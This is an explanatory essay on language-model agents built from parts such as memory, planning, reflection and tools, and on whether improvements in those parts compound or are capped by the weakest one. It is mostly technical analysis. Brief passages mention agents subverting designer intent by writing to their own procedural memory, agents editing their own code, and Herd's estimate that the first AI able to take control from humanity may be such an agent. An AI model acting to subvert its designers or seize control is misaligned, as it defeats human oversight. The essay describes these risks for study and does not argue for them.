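# Language-model agents built from separate parts: do gains in memory, planning, reflection and tools reinforce one another?

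## How an agent is assembled from a language model and separate parts

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by calling a language model repeatedly. After each call, the program checks the model's output for a requested action, such as opening a file or running a search, carries it out, and adds the result to the input for the next call. These agents write software, search the web and do office work. Most also have a memory of past events, a planning step, a step that checks the work and a set of tools. Their builders can change many of these parts without retraining the model.

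Researchers disagree about how building agents from separate parts will affect the pace of AI progress. Some expect improvements in the parts to strengthen one another, so that agents improve faster than the models inside them. Others expect the weakest part to limit the rest, or better models to make the separate parts redundant.

### The model, its window and the code around it

The base model is the trained language model that produces the text of every step. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. The model therefore keeps nothing between calls. Valente (2026) built a small coding agent, Ark, to show how such agents work, and points out in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* that the agent must reconstruct and resend the relevant information before every request.

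The context window, which is the most text the base model can read at one step, limits how much the agent can resend. It is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Compaction Theory* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepts 1,000,000 tokens. They add that reasoning gets worse as the input grows, so the usable window is often much smaller than the official one.

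The scaffold is the prompts and program code that connect the base model to everything else. Many engineers now call it a harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents, most of them coding agents, for *Harness Engineering* (2026), which defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Scaffolds vary widely in size. The research agent mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code, while the largest commercial products run to a million. Ark's central loop is 18 lines long, shorter than its 33-line system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the base model with every request.

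### Two days inside the loop

Suppose that a shop's billing program sometimes charges Japanese customers a hundred times too much, and a developer asks an agent to repair it.

The scaffold assembles the first input from the system prompt, a list of tools, the developer's request and any stored notes that seem relevant, including an old one about the billing tests needing a local database. The base model then writes a plan to reproduce the fault, find the code that converts currencies, correct it and run the tests. Its output ends with a request to search the project for the word "currency". The scaffold runs the search and appends the result to the input for the next call, in which the model requests one of the files. A few turns later, the model produces a correction. The scaffold runs the test suite, and two refund tests fail. It then adds the error messages to the context window and calls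 the model again.

By the afternoon, file contents and test logs have nearly filled the window. Most coding agents then ask the base model to summarise the history and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues trace a similar repair through OpenAI's agent Codex and show what can go wrong. The agent may never fix test failures that the summary omits, and it may forget having made a decision about the repair if that is left out. The full history is still on disk, but summarising it again for every question would be slow and expensive. For a history of 800,000 tokens, they put the price with Claude Fable 5 at $13 and the writing time at about 26 minutes. Scaffolds can also restore some of the lost information. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file and its own saved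 notes after a compaction, and re-reads up to five recently used files.

Before Monday's session ends, the agent stores a record of what it tried and why the refund tests failed. On Tuesday a new session starts with an empty history. If the scaffold fetches Monday's record, the agent resumes work on the refund code. Otherwise, it starts over, as Ark would, because Ark's memory disappears when the program stops. An episodic memory is a store of such records that the scaffold searches when they seem relevant.

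### One name, three forms

The story leaves open how builders make each part, and in 2026 they make them in very different ways.

Coding agents mostly use text files for memory across sessions. Barbaste and colleagues found the most autonomous arrangement in Codex, where a background process extracts notes from recent sessions and a second agent, without network access, merges them into files. Google's Gemini CLI also extracts material from old sessions but holds it in an inbox until the user approves it. Hermes, from Nous Research, injects two files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters. None of the eleven relies mainly on embeddings, the numerical codes that let a program find text with a similar meaning. The simulated household robot in *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) does rely on them. It stores a report in a database after each task and searches those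 reports by similarity when a new task arrives.

Planning is often just an instruction to split the task into smaller ones. The agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral also have a planning mode in which the scaffold restricts the agent to reading, except that Mistral's agent can also write to the plan file. An agent's tools can range from a single command line, as in mini-SWE-agent, to more than a hundred separate functions.

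Checking is the clearest example of how one word can cover different designs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) contrasts a sentence in a project's instruction file, such as "always run the tests before committing a change", with a loop in the program code that implements it. The sentence is a prompt instruction that the base model may or may not act on, while the loop is a separate component that runs every time. In the open-source agent Aider, such a loop looks for code errors and test failures after each edit and sends them back to the base model, by default up to three times. Hermes rejects a final answer if the agent has changed code without fresh evidence that the code works. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a more elaborate component, a "Reflector" that reviews the agent's accumulated experience after every five messages.

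A developer can also train the habit into the base model, so that it appears without any instruction or extra code. As an example involving memory, *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which tested several coding agents, reports that the models in Codex are trained for work that spans more than one context window, including the summary that carries one session over into the next. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between capability in the weights, in the context and in the harness.

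How a part is built affects what an experiment can show about it. If a researcher deletes a checking instruction and the score barely moves, checking may be useless, or the base model may check its work anyway because of its training. Deleting a separate component gives clearer evidence, though the same doubt remains. Researchers can't delete a trained skill without changing the base model, so gains from that skill look like gains from a better model.

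The form of memory management can matter a great deal. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment at Nvidia, compared two ways of shortening an agent's history. Either the scaffold started a summary whenever the window was 80% full, or the base model used commands to choose when to summarise and which events to cover. On 90 questions about US federal finances, with the window cut to 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% under the fixed rule and 56% with the commands. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same commands and instructions, used them in only 4% of tasks and did worse than under the fixed rule when the window was small. Devoto and colleagues suspect that training explains GPT's advantage, but they don't know how any of the models were trained. A result for "memory management" from this study would therefore mean little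 unless it was reported with the form and the base model.

### A vocabulary for the parts

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework that describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and its procedure for choosing among them. Later work often refers to this framework.

Working memory holds the current goal, recent results and intermediate conclusions. It includes slightly more than the context window, since the scaffold can keep variables that it doesn't show to the base model on a given call. The other three memories are long-term. Episodic memory holds past experience, such as Monday's failed repair. Semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent itself, such as that yen amounts have no decimal places. Procedural memory holds know-how, both implicit in the base model's weights and explicit in the agent's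 code. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it write to the others, because it can introduce bugs or subvert what the designers intended.

External actions affect something outside the agent, such as a website, a robot arm or a person in conversation. Most tool calls are external actions. Internal actions work on the agent's own memories. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the base model to update working memory based on what it already contains, and learning writes to long-term memory.

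The agent uses these parts in a repeating decision cycle. In the planning stage, it uses retrieval and reasoning to propose one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, and selects one. In the execution stage, it carries out that action, which may be external or an act of learning. It then takes in any new observations and starts the cycle again. In the billing example, searching for "currency" and storing Monday's record would each be the outcome of one cycle.

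The framework is a vocabulary for describing agents, not a measure of how much each piece helps, and its categories do not neatly match the parts that builders advertise. Reflection, for example, has no category of its own. It counts as reasoning while the result stays in working memory and as learning once the agent stores it. Papers also label memory differently. Sumers and colleagues place Reflexion, an early system that wrote down lessons from its failed attempts, under semantic memory, while Zhou and colleagues place it under episodic experience. A reader comparing two experiments on memory therefore has to check what each store contained.

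Much of this layout is older than language models. Soar, developed in the 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, a program that copies the organisation of human thought. It matches a large set of if-then rules in procedural memory against working memory, ranks the actions they propose and carries out the best one. When no action is valid or several tie, it creates a subgoal. ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human cognition, combines symbolic rules with numerical processes and has detailed models of memory. *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture* (Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) summarises the general pattern as a working memory, a long-term memory for facts and another for skills, and modules for perception and movement. These systems needed many handwritten rules and could handle only situations that logical statements could describe. A language model eases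 both limits. The division into modules also suggests that an engineer could replace one module with a better one without changing the others.

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, calls agents built this way language model cognitive architectures. *Language model cognitive architecture*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong that Herd last edited in 2024, describes the language model as a "cognitive engine" that does much of the thinking, while other components direct it towards goals and fill gaps in its abilities.

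### What it means to improve a part separately

A part improves separately when someone replaces it with a better version and measures the whole agent again with everything else fixed, including the base model, the other parts, the rest of the scaffold, the tasks, and the limits on steps and tokens. The token limit is easy to overlook, but when it is fixed, a larger memory leaves less room in the context window for instructions or tool descriptions.

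Many comparisons change more than one thing at a time. Rombaut cites a study of coding agents that ran one scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another with DeepSeek-V3, so a difference in results could come from either the scaffold or the model. Ark performed much better after Valente changed its base model late in development, but its code was also changing. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework designed to avoid this problem. It divides an agent into modules for perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action, and fixes the type of data that passes from each module to the next. A researcher can then replace one module in a simple agent and rerun the same tasks without rewriting the rest.

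With two parts, four measurements are enough. Let $S_0$ be the score of the original agent, $S_A$ and $S_B$ the scores after upgrading only part A or only part B, and $S_{AB}$ the score after upgrading both. The interaction is the joint gain minus the two separate gains:

$$I = (S_{AB} - S_0) - (S_A - S_0) - (S_B - S_0)$$

Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks, 46% with a better memory, 44% with better planning and 55% with both. The separate gains add up to 10 percentage points and the joint gain is 15, so the interaction is +5 points. If the agent with both upgrades completed only 47%, the interaction would be −3 points, and each upgrade would add less alongside the other than it does alone.

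The interaction between two parts can be positive even when neither makes the other any better. Suppose a task requires the agent to both recall the right fact and make the right plan, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. The agent then succeeds 25% of the time. Raising either chance to 70% increases success to 35%, a gain of 10 points. Raising both increases it to 49%, a gain of 24 points, which is 4 more than the two separate gains combined. Scores near 100% have the opposite effect and lower the measured interaction, because they leave little room for a second gain.

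The argument about fast progress involves time, which this arithmetic leaves out. Stored records of failed repairs might help engineers, or the agent itself, write a better testing tool next month, even if memory and tools show no interaction when measured today. Herd's argument that gains in each part strengthen the others therefore raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether improving several parts together yields more than the sum of the gains from improving each alone. The second is whether progress in one part speeds up progress in another.

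## The case that gains in each part strengthen the others

Herd published the argument in 2023, when programmers had just begun to run language models in loops. He had spent about 23 years studying complex human thought using neural-network models of brain function. He wanted to work out what would happen if engineers gave a language model the mental faculties it lacked.

### The premises

Herd compared a language model on its own to a person with a superb automatic command of language but no episodic memory and no executive function. Psychologists use "executive function" to mean the ways the brain directs its own processing, such as choosing a goal, noticing that an approach has failed and returning to a task after a distraction. In an agent, it covers both planning and reflection. People who use a chatbot supply executive function themselves when they decide what to ask, judge the answer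 and try another prompt if it is poor.

Herd's second premise was that engineers could add both faculties with little computing power. A script can prompt the base model to split a goal into sub-goals, and later to judge whether it has achieved the current one. A search over text files saved at earlier steps provides a crude episodic memory. None of this involves training a model, which needs far more computing power, so Herd expected individuals and small companies to contribute alongside the large laboratories.

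The third premise came from cognitive science. Herd regards human intelligence as more than the sum of separate abilities, because memory, planning and judgement work better together. He expected an agent with roughly the same design to benefit in the same way. He wrote, "Improvements to each now improve the others", and counted this as a new source of compounding progress.

The comparison with the brain can't by itself establish that gains in one part of an agent strengthen the others. Human faculties develop together and exchange rich signals over dense connections, while an agent's parts mostly pass each other short pieces of text. Herd acknowledged this difference but thought text and simple software interfaces would carry enough information for a good deal of useful thinking. The argument therefore depends on the particular ways one part might help another.

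### How one part could help another

Episodic memory can make the context window more useful. GPT-4, the strongest model Herd discussed, seemed to do better with a short, relevant prompt than with a full window. If the scaffold stores old material elsewhere and fetches only what is relevant to the current step, the base model has less irrelevant text to read. In the billing repair, for instance, it would read one note about the refund tests instead of all of Monday's logs. The benefit depends on the search finding the right notes, since the wrong ones add irrelevant text.

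Executive function can improve that search by producing a better query, with no change to the memory store. Herd's example is an agent that fails to order a hairbrush. A memory search for "hairbrush" might return little of use, so the scaffold first prompts the base model to identify which part of the task went wrong. If the agent found a hairbrush but couldn't complete the order, it should search for past orders from similar websites. If it never found one, it should search for occasions when a hairbrush appeared under another name.

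In Devoto and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol benefited from control over its own context, but Claude Opus 5.5 seldom used it, so a model given this control does not always have the skill to use it.

Memory can also help planning. People tend to plan in large chunks and work out the details later. An agent could do the same by keeping an outline in the context window, storing the detailed steps and fetching each one when it is needed. Herd applied the same idea to hard decisions. An agent could explore more options than fit in the window, store the estimated outcome of each and compare them afterwards. The stored steps of the chosen option would then serve as the plan.

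For tools, Herd drew on HuggingGPT, a 2023 system that let ChatGPT choose among AI models in the public Hugging Face library. ChatGPT read descriptions of the models and one to 40 examples of correct requests, but its requests still failed fairly often. An agent that checks each result can notice a failure, then reword the request, try another tool or ask a person. With an episodic memory, it can also look up whether a tool has worked on a similar problem.

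These mechanisms do not all imply that a gain in one part makes a gain in another more valuable. Suppose a tool works with probability $p$, and a perfect check allows one independent retry after a failure. Success rises from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^2$, so the check adds $p(1-p)$. This gain grows from 9 percentage points for a tool that works 10% of the time to 25 points for one that works half the time, then shrinks to less than 5 points for one that works 95% of the time. Upgrading the tool from 70% to 95% adds 25 points and adding the check to the original tool adds 21, but doing both adds only about 30, roughly 16 points less than the sum of the separate gains. The check helps at every level, but with good tools, checking and tool quality are partly substitutes.

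### The evidence available in 2023

AutoGPT, an open-source program that became popular that spring, already had a basic version of most of these parts. It prompted the base model to split the user's goals into sub-goals and choose an action for each. It then called the model again to judge whether the action had succeeded, and either tried again or moved on. It could search the web, decide where to look next and write text, including code that contained bugs. It also saved text from earlier steps and searched it by similarity of meaning. Its standing prompts included the advice that thinking about similar events would help the model remember.

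Herd was impressed that AutoGPT tried new approaches after a failure without detailed instructions. But it got stuck in loops and wandered off its task, which reminded him of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex. He thought there were obvious remedies, such as asking the base model whether the recent past seemed repetitive, or putting the long-term goal back into the prompt at intervals. He admitted that AutoGPT had achieved little of use and that he didn't know how well its memory worked. The program showed that one person could connect the parts, but it gave no measurement of whether improving one part helped another.

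The best measurement came from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park, O'Brien and colleagues filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, all run by a version of GPT-3.5. Each character kept a record of what it observed. From time to time the model drew more general conclusions from that record, called reflections, and it also planned each character's day. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the characters with different parts of the system switched off. They also asked crowdworkers to answer in character. One hundred evaluators ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to the one used for chess players.

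| Available to the character when answering | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, planning and reflection | 29.89 |
| Observations and planning | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker answering in character | 22.95 |
| None of the three | 21.21 |

Every part helped. Removing reflection lowered the score by 3.0 points, then removing planning lowered it by another 1.2, and removing the record of observations lowered it by another 4.4. The full system scored well above the crowdworkers, who probably put in less effort than an expert would.

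These ratings can't be used to tell whether the parts interact, though, because the researchers removed them in a single order. To calculate how planning and reflection affect each other, they would also have needed a character with observations and reflection but no plans. Reflection does require memory in this design, since the base model writes reflections from stored observations, but a better memory wouldn't necessarily improve reflection.

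Park and colleagues ran the town once with the full system and withheld parts only during the interviews, so every version of a character had lived through the same events. This made the comparison fair, and they considered it conservative, because a character without plans or reflections would have behaved differently from the start. But it also removed any advantage that might have built up over the two days, which is what we would need to measure to show that gains compound.

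### Why a larger sum is not yet compounding

Herd's claim could describe static synergy, a positive interaction between upgrades, or dynamic compounding, in which improving one part makes another *improve faster*. An agent can have the first without the second, and the two produce very different performance curves over time.

Suppose an agent has four parts and completes a task only if all four work. Each part initially works 20% of the time, independently of the others, and engineers improve each by 2 percentage points a month until it reaches a ceiling of 90%. Progress on one part does not affect progress on the others.

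| Month | Each part works | Success if all four improve | Growth over previous ten months | Success if only one improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.16% | | 0.16% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.6% | ×16 | 0.32% |
| 20 | 60% | 13% | ×5.1 | 0.48% |
| 30 | 80% | 41% | ×3.2 | 0.64% |
| 40 | 90% | 66% | ×1.6 | 0.72% |
| 50 | 90% | 66% | ×1.0 | 0.72% |

Static synergy is very strong here. By month 30, improving one part alone has raised success by about half a percentage point, so the four separate gains add up to roughly 2 points, while improving all four together has raised it by 41. Someone who watched only the first 20 months would have seen an 81-fold improvement and might well have expected it to continue.

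The growth is nevertheless slowing throughout. With $n$ parts that each start at level $a$ and gain $b$ a month, the agent's success before any part reaches its ceiling is

$$P(t) = (a + bt)^n$$

which for large $t$ grows like $t^n$. The growth rate relative to the current level is $nb/(a+bt)$. In this example it falls from 40% a month at the start to 10% at month 30. Adding parts makes the early rise steeper, but the rate still falls. In exponential growth it would stay constant. Once the parts reach their ceilings, growth stops altogether, and the agent remains at 66% because four parts at 90% leave that much.

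Now suppose there is feedback, so that each month every part gains a tenth of the average level of the other three. The first month's gain is again 2 points, but the gains get larger as the parts improve. After ten months each part works 52% of the time, compared with 40% without feedback, and the agent succeeds on 7.2% of tasks instead of 2.6%. The success rate grows exponentially, by 46% a month, until the parts reach their ceilings in month 16 instead of month 35. Feedback of this kind gets the agent to its maximum success rate sooner, but that maximum is still 66%.

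The strength of the feedback matters as well. If a fourfold improvement in the other parts only doubles the speed at which a part improves, each part grows roughly like $t^2$. The four-part agent then grows like $t^8$, which is fast but eventually falls behind any exponential. To predict an explosion, we therefore need to know how much each part helps the others improve and for how long, not just that it helps.

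Exponential growth would not prove that the parts strengthen one another. If outside investment improved every part by a fixed percentage each month, their combined performance would grow exponentially even if no part helped another. Attributing rapid progress to compounding requires showing that one part began to improve faster because another got better.

### Where feedback could come from

Most of the mechanisms that Herd described in 2023 help an agent with its current task but don't prepare it better for the next one. These include a cleaner context window, a better memory search and recovery from a failed tool call. Notes about which tools have failed are an exception, because they accumulate from one task to the next.

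Herd put more emphasis on this kind of learning in *Real AGI*, a short post from 2024. It defines "real AGI" as a reasoning, reflective entity with autonomy and learning, and says that each of these capacities tends to make the others work better. Its main example is a loop between reasoning and learning. An agent can store the results of slow, laborious reasoning, then use the strategies it has learned to reason more efficiently. If it uses the time saved to solve new problems, it has more to store, and the loop continues. The loop probably weakens once the agent has met most of the problems that recur in its job, and the agent would store and reuse a wrong lesson just as easily as a right one.

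Readers of the post objected that connecting the parts would be much harder than Herd suggested. One argued that the connections would have to be learned, which would create a bottleneck, and that a single, cleverly trained system might well succeed first. Herd conceded that two earlier projects to join the components of cognitive architectures had been "a nightmare", but replied that language models make the job easier because they are general enough to control other components and interpret their output. That is a reasonable answer for components that exchange text, and the coding agents described earlier support it to some extent.

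By April 2025 Herd had become more cautious about what agents could do with their existing parts. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares an agent without lasting memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn the subtleties of the job. Such an agent must also repeat the reasoning behind an insight each time it needs it, and may not reach the same answer. The evaluation group METR has published a well-known exponential trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but Herd suggests that the tasks behind it may have needed little memory.

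Memory systems already existed in 2025. Herd listed managing the context window, searching a store of past inputs and outputs, and fine-tuning (further training of the weights). But he knew of no agent that used them to direct its own long-term learning. He thought this was because agents were not yet competent enough in general to decide what was worth remembering.

This led Herd to a different picture of synergy, in which progress might become nonlinear through what he called "unblockings". Better memory software, for example, achieves little until the agent's executive function crosses the threshold needed to direct it, and then becomes valuable. An unblocking could look sudden from the outside, but it is a one-time gain from work engineers have already done. Progress would keep accelerating only if each unblocking made the next one come sooner. This picture also implies long periods in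 which improving a part yields almost nothing.

Funding may create another feedback loop. Herd worried in the same post that even limited success with agents would attract more funding and effort. If more useful agents bring in more money, and that money produces better parts, each round of progress helps produce the next. The strength of this loop depends on customers and investors as much as on the agent's design. Cheap experiments also attract more contributors, which speeds up work on every part but doesn't by itself make progress accelerate.

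In June 2026 Herd and several collaborators published a series of posts on continual learning, which they define as lasting updates to an agent while it is in use. Herd described himself as a minority contributor. The series lists five things that such updates can change:

- the base model's weights, as when the coding company Cursor retrains its model on data from users, sometimes every five hours
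- the context window, which can hold a long record of earlier attempts
- external memory, including the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session
- the scaffold, for example by changing when the agent plans and when it acts
- the tools, which an agent can write for itself and keep.

The series then describes how a lesson could move between these places. An agent fails at a task, reflects on the failure, works out a better approach and stores it in memory. It retrieves the approach for the next few similar tasks. Training then gradually builds the approach into the weights, so that the base model uses it without looking it up or reasoning it through. Reflection has improved memory, and memory has improved the base model, which can now attempt harder tasks and learn from those. Of everything in Herd's work, this comes closest to dynamic compounding, because one part's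 output becomes material for improving another.

Herd and his collaborators also expect agents to learn how to learn. Designing better ways to update agents is part of AI research, which AI companies are eager for agents to do. Agents should get better at this work with experience, and so improve how later agents learn. An agent's ability would then help determine how fast that ability improves. Early attempts at this include agents that edit their own code.

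The series does not estimate how strong this loop would be, and Herd and his collaborators said they hadn't had time to define milestones or forecast them. They also listed several ways the loop could stall. Simple methods of updating the weights often damage abilities the model already has, and it is frequently unclear what an agent should learn from a given piece of work. A badly made tool can make an agent permanently worse, and choosing the right tool gets harder when there are thousands. They saw continual learning as a matter of degree and thought major advances in AI might not need a breakthrough in it.

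### What Herd has changed his mind about

Herd called much of the original argument speculative and optimistic. He expected some of the proposed combinations to fail, perhaps for deep reasons, and thought that progress in large models might overtake the approach. Calls to the best models would take time and money, which could slow the work or push it in a less human-like direction. He declined to give dates, and doubted that the added faculties would be enough to make the models of 2023 dangerous.

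Several of these caveats proved justified. In June 2026 Herd wrote that his early work on language model cognitive architectures had been largely wrong about the speed and order of developments. AutoGPT and similar programs, which had searchable memories and scripted executive function, did not quickly become useful. He claimed credit for predicting that developers would concentrate on deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, but accepted that training had supplied much of what he had expected scaffolds to provide. Episodic memory was only then becoming useful, in the form of notes kept by coding agents and searchable stores in some personal assistants.

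In February 2026 Herd repeated his claim that improvements to memory and executive function strengthen each other, but doubted that agents need continual learning to reach human-level ability or to speed up AI research substantially. He also reported evidence that complicates his claim about synergy, from *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025). Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that most helped on each type of problem. This sometimes raised performance considerably, but lowered it almost as often, and the losses tended to be larger for weaker models. Herd noted that they had not tried it on the strongest model in their study, so the result may not hold for better ones.

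By June he estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI able to take control from humanity would be a language model with added human-like faculties. He now expects developers to add those faculties through training as well as scaffolding, which makes the forecast broader than his original one.

The slow start is mainly evidence against the premise that the missing faculties would be easy to add. It is weaker evidence about synergy, because AutoGPT's memory and self-checking worked too poorly to show how good versions would affect each other. In the four-part example, an agent whose parts each work 20% of the time completes about one task in 600, and doubling the quality of any single part raises that only to about one in 300. Early disappointment is therefore compatible with either strong synergy or none, and only experiments that vary the parts in combination can distinguish the two.

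## The case that the weakest part sets the limit

The disappointing agents of 2023 are also consistent with the view that one bad part holds back all the others, however good they are. The most detailed version of this view comes from an attempt to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of ability that people have.

### Ten abilities and a zero

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measured this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistics on which test scores rise and fall together. Almost all major intelligence tests follow this theory. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from it, adapted human tests for each, and made each worth a tenth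 of the total score. They then scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
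| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The tests measure whether a system can use what it learned earlier, such as by recalling the main conflict in a film the user showed it last weekend. A base model with fixed weights can't do this once the information has left its context window.

These abilities don't correspond exactly to an agent's parts. Long-term storage covers both episodic memory and continual learning, and planning counts for only one point under on-the-spot reasoning. Reflection and tools don't have their own rows.

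Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its horsepower. By this reasoning, GPT-5 could get much better at mathematics without becoming much more capable overall, because it would still forget everything between sessions.

Their headline score, however, is an average, so weakness in one ability doesn't reduce the points earned for another. Full marks for memory add ten points even if the system cannot reason at all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% with nothing for memory storage and still be severely limited by its amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

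Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why the weakness is easy to overlook. They say developers use "capability contortions", in which a strong ability covers for a weak one. A developer might load an entire codebase into a huge context window, using working memory in place of long-term storage, or connect a search tool so that the model can look up facts it would otherwise misremember. The summaries and note files of coding agents serve the same purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the huge window expensive and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

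The engine analogy fits less well when one part can compensate for another. If a large context window can partly replace long-term memory, the weakest part doesn't strictly set the limit, at least on tasks short enough for the replacement to work.

In the companion article *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, one of the paper's co-authors and a journalist wrote that ordinary engineering could probably close every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. A model can't reach that score without more than half the points for memory storage, so the forecast assumes that this bottleneck will be at least partly removed.

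The scores are now old, and newer ones are hard to find. In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still showed scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a November paper, still used the original table. Early in 2026, Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that GPT-5.4 inside an agent would score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

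Anyone who rescores the 2026 models will have to decide whether an agent's note files count as memory or as a contortion, meaning a workaround for missing memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions more broadly whether tests designed for people measure the same property in a machine, particularly when systems differ in their memory and tools.

### From the average to the minimum

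Suppose an agent's work passes through five stages, and all of them must succeed. Four stages work 90% of the time and the fifth works 30% of the time, independently of one another. The agent succeeds with probability

$$0.9^4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.20$$

Perfecting all four strong stages raises this to only 0.30. Bringing the weak stage up to 0.9 instead gives 0.59.

A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving the strong stages can't raise overall success above 0.30. A 10% relative improvement in any stage raises overall success by 10%, but the weakest stage matters more because it has more room to improve. Its success rate could more than triple, while a stage at 0.9 can improve by only a ninth.

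The power mean gives a whole family of rules for combining $n$ parts with qualities $q_1, \dots, q_n$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, so strength in one part fully makes up for weakness in another. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum, so only the worst part counts. These rules give very different results for the five-stage agent.

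| Rule | Original agent | Four strong parts perfected | Weak part raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($p = 1$) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean ($p \to 0$) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Minimum ($p \to -\infty$) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Even under the average, fixing the weak part gains more, but only because it has more room to improve. To compare the rules fairly, we can ask what a small improvement in part $i$ is worth:

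$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{M_p}{q_i}\right)^{1-p}$$

In this agent the strong parts are three times as good as the weak one, so a small gain in the weak part is worth $3^{1-p}$ times as much as the same gain in a strong part. This ratio is 1 at $p = 1$, 3 at $p = 0$ and 9 at $p = -1$, and it grows without limit as $p$ falls and the rule approaches the minimum.

The same formula also produces the synergy that Herd hoped for. Whenever $p$ is below 1, improving any other part makes an improvement in part $i$ more valuable, because it raises $M_p$. If an agent needs both its memory and its planning to work, raising the quality of its memory by 0.1 adds 9 percentage points to its success rate when planning is at 0.9, but only 1 point when planning is at 0.1. An observer would say that the two parts strengthen each other in the first case, and would call planning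 a bottleneck in the second.

Synergy and bottlenecks both arise when parts complement each other, meaning that improving one part helps more when the others are good and less when they are weak. In the extreme case, a system performs only as well as its weakest part. If such a system has two equally good parts, upgrading either one alone gains nothing, so the entire gain from upgrading both comes from their interaction. If the parts' contributions simply added up, there would be neither synergy nor bottlenecks. People who expect rapid gains and people who expect a bottleneck can therefore agree about how the parts combine and disagree only about how soon the weakest part will improve.

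The choice of rule also affects how fast the agent improves. If the agent's performance is the product of its parts' performance, its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates, so a stalled part removes only its own contribution. Once the strong parts approach their ceilings, however, further growth has to come from the weak one. If the agent's performance is instead the minimum of its parts' performance, the agent never improves faster than its worst part.

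### A score that penalises gaps

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied the power mean, $M_p$, to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. Fourati objected that an ordinary average lets a system look general while failing completely at something essential, and proposed instead averaging $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

| | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -0.5$ | $p = -1$ | Overall |
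|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's average is a point higher here than in the table from Hendrycks and colleagues. Its overall score is less than half that average.

A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other scores are. Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth, described as a minimal detectable competence. Without this floor, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%. The mean also depends on the size of the floor, and no memory test is precise enough to show which size is right. With ten abilities, a floor a thousand times smaller halves the mean, so a floor of one billionth would give about 8%, and a floor of one thousandth about 31%.

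Fourati also simulated a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. The ordinary average rises by only 3 points, but the overall score under Fourati's formula more than doubles, to about 55%. The increase is so large because a zero on any one ability sharply lowers the overall score under this formula, so it doesn't show that a real model with a modest memory would be twice as capable.

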